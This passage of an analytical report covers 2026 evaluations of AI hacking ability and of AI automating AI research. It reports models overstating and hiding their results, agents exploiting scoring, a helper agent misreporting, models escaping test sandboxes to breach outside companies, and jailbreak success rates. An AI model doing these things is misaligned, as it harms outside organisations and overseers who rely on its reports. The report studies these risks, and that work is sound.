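| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates | Overstates success against a fully updated network |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates their ability |
| No person helped, and the budget was limited | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model |
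| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

How much the safeguards matter depends on who is attacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. That figure overstates the risk, because OpenAI also monitors conversations and can ban users. Results without safeguards are most relevant to users OpenAI has approved for fewer restrictions and to anyone who steals the model.

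The head start gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, although they still had no passwords. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, but much better evidence about what they can do once inside. Human attackers often get that far by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

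The lack of active defenders is probably the most important condition. If security staff had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would succeed 11% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours 45% of the time, and one lasting just over five hours 76% of the time. The 5% is invented, and a faster attack might be easier to notice, but the calculation shows why defenders should care about speed as well as success rates.

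Real networks do not always have effective defenders either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which US government staff, acting as attackers, gained deep access to two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one of the two detected and contained the initial intrusion. These cases show that an undefended test range is less artificial than it sounds, though two are too few to estimate how often defenders fail.

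### Real products and OpenAI's Critical rating

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
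| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even specialists had trouble predicting what a model would find difficult. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile device. It also found one in a common browser, but the exploit worked only in a test with one of the browser's main protections disabled. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In separate tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so the skill that matters most against active defenders had barely improved.

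OpenAI's experts ran longer tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They gave Astra the source code, standard tools and a goal, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and gave it no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the released version, and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Testers rarely get to correct an artificial condition and measure the difference. In this case, the missing protections delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

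These successes seem to conflict with Irregular's result. OpenAI's longer runs, helper agents and internet access may explain the difference, since Irregular's tests had no public internet access. OpenAI also chose its own targets and reported two successes without saying how many other targets Astra failed to break. Irregular's figures are more useful for estimating how often the model succeeds, while OpenAI's examples are more useful for showing what it can do with more time and help from other agents.

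OpenAI's framework sets two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it had, based on the model's large gains over Sol on exploit benchmarks, its use of two zero-days during the rebuilt ExploitBench, and the expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system.

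The published evidence for the first condition is incomplete, because two products fall short of "many" and Irregular found no success against fully hardened ones. The evidence for the second became stronger in December, when AISI judged that Zero Energy supported the rating. OpenAI still had good reason not to wait, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It delayed parts of Astra's development and initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

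### Models that broke into real systems

Four AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems during tests. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, another benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security.

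The four incidents at Anthropic had a different cause. The company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

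These incidents are strong evidence of ability on real targets, because nobody had prepared those targets for a test. They cannot give a success rate, since failed attempts would attract less attention, and they are weak evidence about performance against good defences. They are consistent with AISI's April results, which had suggested that models could attack small, weakly defended networks by themselves.

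The puzzles and ranges did not measure whether a model would leave the test environment without permission. OpenAI has since built a test for this, using very difficult or impossible tasks with decoy systems nearby. Sol targeted the decoys in about half the runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in this test does not establish that Astra will be reliable elsewhere.

### How attackers have used AI

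Criminals and governments were using AI agents to hack well before a model could complete The Last Ones. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The AI sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

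An unaided agent's failure on a test therefore gave false reassurance about what people could do with one. A person can choose an easy target, notice invented results and restart the agent when it gets stuck. Zero Energy does not address this, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Developers' reports probably also miss many cases, because developers cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers.

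Damage depends on much more than the ability these tests measure. For example, a test of how well models attack networks would not have predicted the theft in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). The attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (December 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

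### More flaws and slow repairs

By mid-November 2026, security organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

Even if the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This count doesn't measure damage, because a flaw that attackers use once counts the same as one they use against thousands of companies. The 2026 figure may also rise as investigators discover older attacks.

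The increase in recorded flaws reflects effort as well as ability. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits to spend on it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used software that people had already checked with several AI tools.

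Repairs have not kept up with the flaws AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count of Anthropic's public list of these flaws. Software maintainers had fixed 217, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed. This puts the share fixed at about 4%, although some of the reports were probably recent. Large companies can fix flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

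Even a published fix creates a temporary risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill. If a company installs fixes after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to turn a fix into an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. Finding flaws faster would not help this company unless it also installed the fixes faster.

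### Why the comparison with drugs is weaker here

Tests on real products are unusually good evidence of hacking ability. The browser that OpenAI attacked in its laboratory was the same program that people use at home, whereas a rat in a drug test differs from a patient. Simulated networks match their real counterparts less closely, but they still run real software.

Attackers can also tolerate many failures, because one success may be enough. If a $168 attack succeeded against only one in 20 networks like Zero Energy, an attacker would spend about $3,400 on model use for each success. A drug that helped only one patient in 20 would probably fail its trial. However, the attempts are not fully independent, since defenders who notice the first attack will be better prepared for the next.

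Diseases rarely change in response to a published trial, although bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics. Defenders, however, can respond to a hacking demonstration within days. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws that Astra found to the software's makers, so the same attacks should stop working once users install the fixes. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) describes a free scanning service that the Google subsidiary Wiz offers to operators of infrastructure such as railways and hospitals. By prompting defenders to act, a demonstration can make predictions based on it less accurate, although the next model may find flaws that the defenders missed.

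### Whether defences and incentives will limit the harm

A sceptic can accept all the evidence of ability and still expect only a moderate rise in damage. No public test has shown a model defeating a well-staffed security team, and Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which rivalled an early version of Mythos on several benchmarks. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, so finding more flaws may not add much damage.

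Hacking is also only part of a criminal's work. Someone still has to choose victims, negotiate ransoms, launder money and avoid arrest. The formula used earlier for programmers applies here too. If breaking in takes 20% of a gang's time, making it instant would increase the number of attacks by only 25%, unless AI speeds up the other work too.

Cheaper attacks could change who is worth attacking. An attack makes financial sense if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If 20 hours of an expert's time cost $2,000, attacking a target worth $10,000 makes sense only if the chance of success is above 20%. If using a model costs $168 instead, the minimum falls to 1.7%. Small companies that were not worth an expert's time might then become targets, and few of them have staff watching their networks around the clock. Governments and terrorists may not need a financial gain.

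Restrictions on access may also be a large part of why the damage has been limited so far. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses to build exploits. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The sceptic has a stronger case about well-defended organisations than about the many that install updates late, but we cannot tell from the record so far how either group would fare if anyone could use these models without restrictions.

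AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, people could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability so quickly. Once one does, users will be able to remove its safeguards.

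## Automated AI research: from short tasks to whole projects

Dangerous hacking abilities can spread within months because developers improve their models quickly. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, abilities in every dangerous field might arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Developers therefore set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, even though faster research harms nobody directly.

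Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives this reason. It adds that AI research is easier to assess than research in other sensitive fields, such as energy or weapons. The threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

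- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI advances, or Anthropic expects it to advance, at "double the rate of progress" seen without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since progress also depends on computing power. For example, if the rate rose with the square root of researchers' output, they would need to produce four times as much to double it.

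### Short tasks and the time horizon

Developers cannot wait a year to see how much each new model speeds up research, so they use quicker surrogates, often engineering tasks that a computer can score. The benchmark PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model and ten hours on one chip, then measures how much the agent's training improves the model. The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a contest to train a small language model quickly, in 153 runs of up to eight days each. Its researchers were not confident that methods found this way would work for training large models.

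METR's time horizon combines many tasks into one measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

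chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of ten hours and succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. Then k is 0.86, and the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

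A ten-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster. The human times come from people new to the task, so someone who already knew the project might finish sooner.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR currently estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or grown about sevenfold a year. But reviewers who checked runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% illegitimate, because some agents exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

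### Chaining steps together

A research project has many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete all 20 steps of a 20-step project 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
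| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

These figures are too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. An agent that fixes four out of five mistakes raises its success rate per step from 95% to 99% and its chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to 82%.

Extrapolations from short tasks to whole projects are too optimistic if an early mistake spoils the later work. A test of a single step usually starts from correct material, but in a project the agent has to build on its own earlier work. If it chooses unsuitable data in the second step of a 20-step project, it may carry out the other 19 steps perfectly and still produce a worthless result.

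Repeated attempts may not be independent either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent solves the mixed tasks half the time, then out of 12 such tasks it fails six on the first attempt, on average. Four of those six are tasks it never solves, so a second attempt at the six succeeds on only one. The agent's overall success rate is 50%, but its chance of success after a failure is 17%.

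A project may also depend on one decision that is much harder than the rest. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on each of 19 routine steps but only a 20% chance of choosing a good direction, it will complete the project about 17% of the time. Perfecting the routine steps would raise this only to 20%.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a useful discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Epoch AI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

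On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding improvements that did not come from the method, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation, deliberately producing a winner's curse. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely. Anyone using such an agent would have to check its work carefully, which would take up some of the time it saved.

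Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

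The test used only one invention, SDPO, which is a demanding standard because it is a published success and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably achieve less. The result shows that the agents did not match a good human paper, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher given the same computing power.

### Two unpublished research questions

Sol and Fable 5 had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no such score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing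 power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

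The main problem was the agents' judgement. They began with ideas similar to the human authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then used the remaining days to write a paper arguing that no such approach could work.

AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. They repaired smaller mistakes well, and in five cases the main agent caught a helper agent misreporting results. This pattern resembles the example above, in which routine steps nearly always succeed but the project depends on choosing a good direction.

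The AI reviewers might eventually help solve this problem, because developers could train agents to satisfy a reliable judge of research. But these reviewers assessed only bad papers, so their rejections could reflect either good judgement or a tendency to reject almost everything. Only a test that included some good papers could distinguish between the two.

Kirgis's team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw mostly the same weaknesses. But Sol found a realistic dataset, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones. Sol also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, while the Opus agents had used less than half of theirs.

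The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team also disclosed that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Neither bias is likely to explain such low scores, but two questions cannot represent all AI research. The team also could not test Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research as a safeguard. If those limits also applied in Epoch's test, they may partly explain the 2% result.

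Newer models still have weaknesses in ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies nevertheless report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that most people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and that Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company's 81-page safety document on the models does not mention Sol's role in training Luna.

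Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of directional decisions. People could still have contributed more than 10% of the value, because some decisions matter much more than others. In the experiment by Kirgis's team, a few early choices made most of the agents' later work useless.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were using agents more, but they also had more computing power, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI alone.

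Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In METR's 2025 programming trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic's survey mostly recorded impressions and did not clearly measure any particular kind of uplift. In a May 2026 review, METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

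The best published evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They compared the growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

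| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose by 90%, AI alone would have raised it by 72%, to about 1.7 times its old value. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

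These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress has doubled, the level Anthropic's threshold uses. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public August report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded this. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

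Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even with full access, the measure would be a surrogate, because it covers performance on well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how closely that performance tracks broader ability.

The acceleration and the rejected papers are compatible. If AI instantly did the engineering that once took half of a team's time, the team could double its output while people still chose every research direction. A company could therefore approach Anthropic's threshold with agents that cannot complete an original research project alone.

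### Checkable answers and fast-improving models

Kirgis and colleagues argue that tests with automatic scoring leave out important parts of research, such as choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when an approach has failed. METR's own findings support this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence of engineering ability, but much weaker evidence that an agent can run a project.

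How much this matters depends on how AI companies make progress. If most progress comes from trying many changes and keeping those that raise a reliable score, agents can contribute a great deal without good judgement about research questions. Mathematicians can similarly discard bad proofs when a computer checks them. Kirgis's team says it does not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

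AI systems' failures may also be short-lived. *ImportAI 449* reports that PostTrainBench scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. Import AI (2026) reports that a system called Locus had reached 44.7% by August 2026, and that it beat the human baseline when its developer gave it far more computing power. Locus is software built around language models, so some of its gain probably came from better elicitation of those models' abilities.

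The trend in time horizons gives a rough estimate of when agents might manage longer projects. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of human work, takes 3.3 doublings. At 129 days each, that is about 14 months, or 11 to 17 months across the confidence interval. This assumes the trend continues beyond the range METR can measure reliably. Even then, the agent would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

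There is less evidence that agents' research judgement is improving this fast. With more reasoning effort, the agents Kirgis's team tested wrote better papers but still gave up on good ideas too early. In Epoch's test, the newer models probably scored higher mostly because they remembered the answer. To measure real improvement, researchers need new, unpublished questions for each generation of models, and enough of them to detect a change.

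They also have to work quickly. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice their old rate, the models made as much progress during METR's 11-week assessment as they used to make in 22 weeks.
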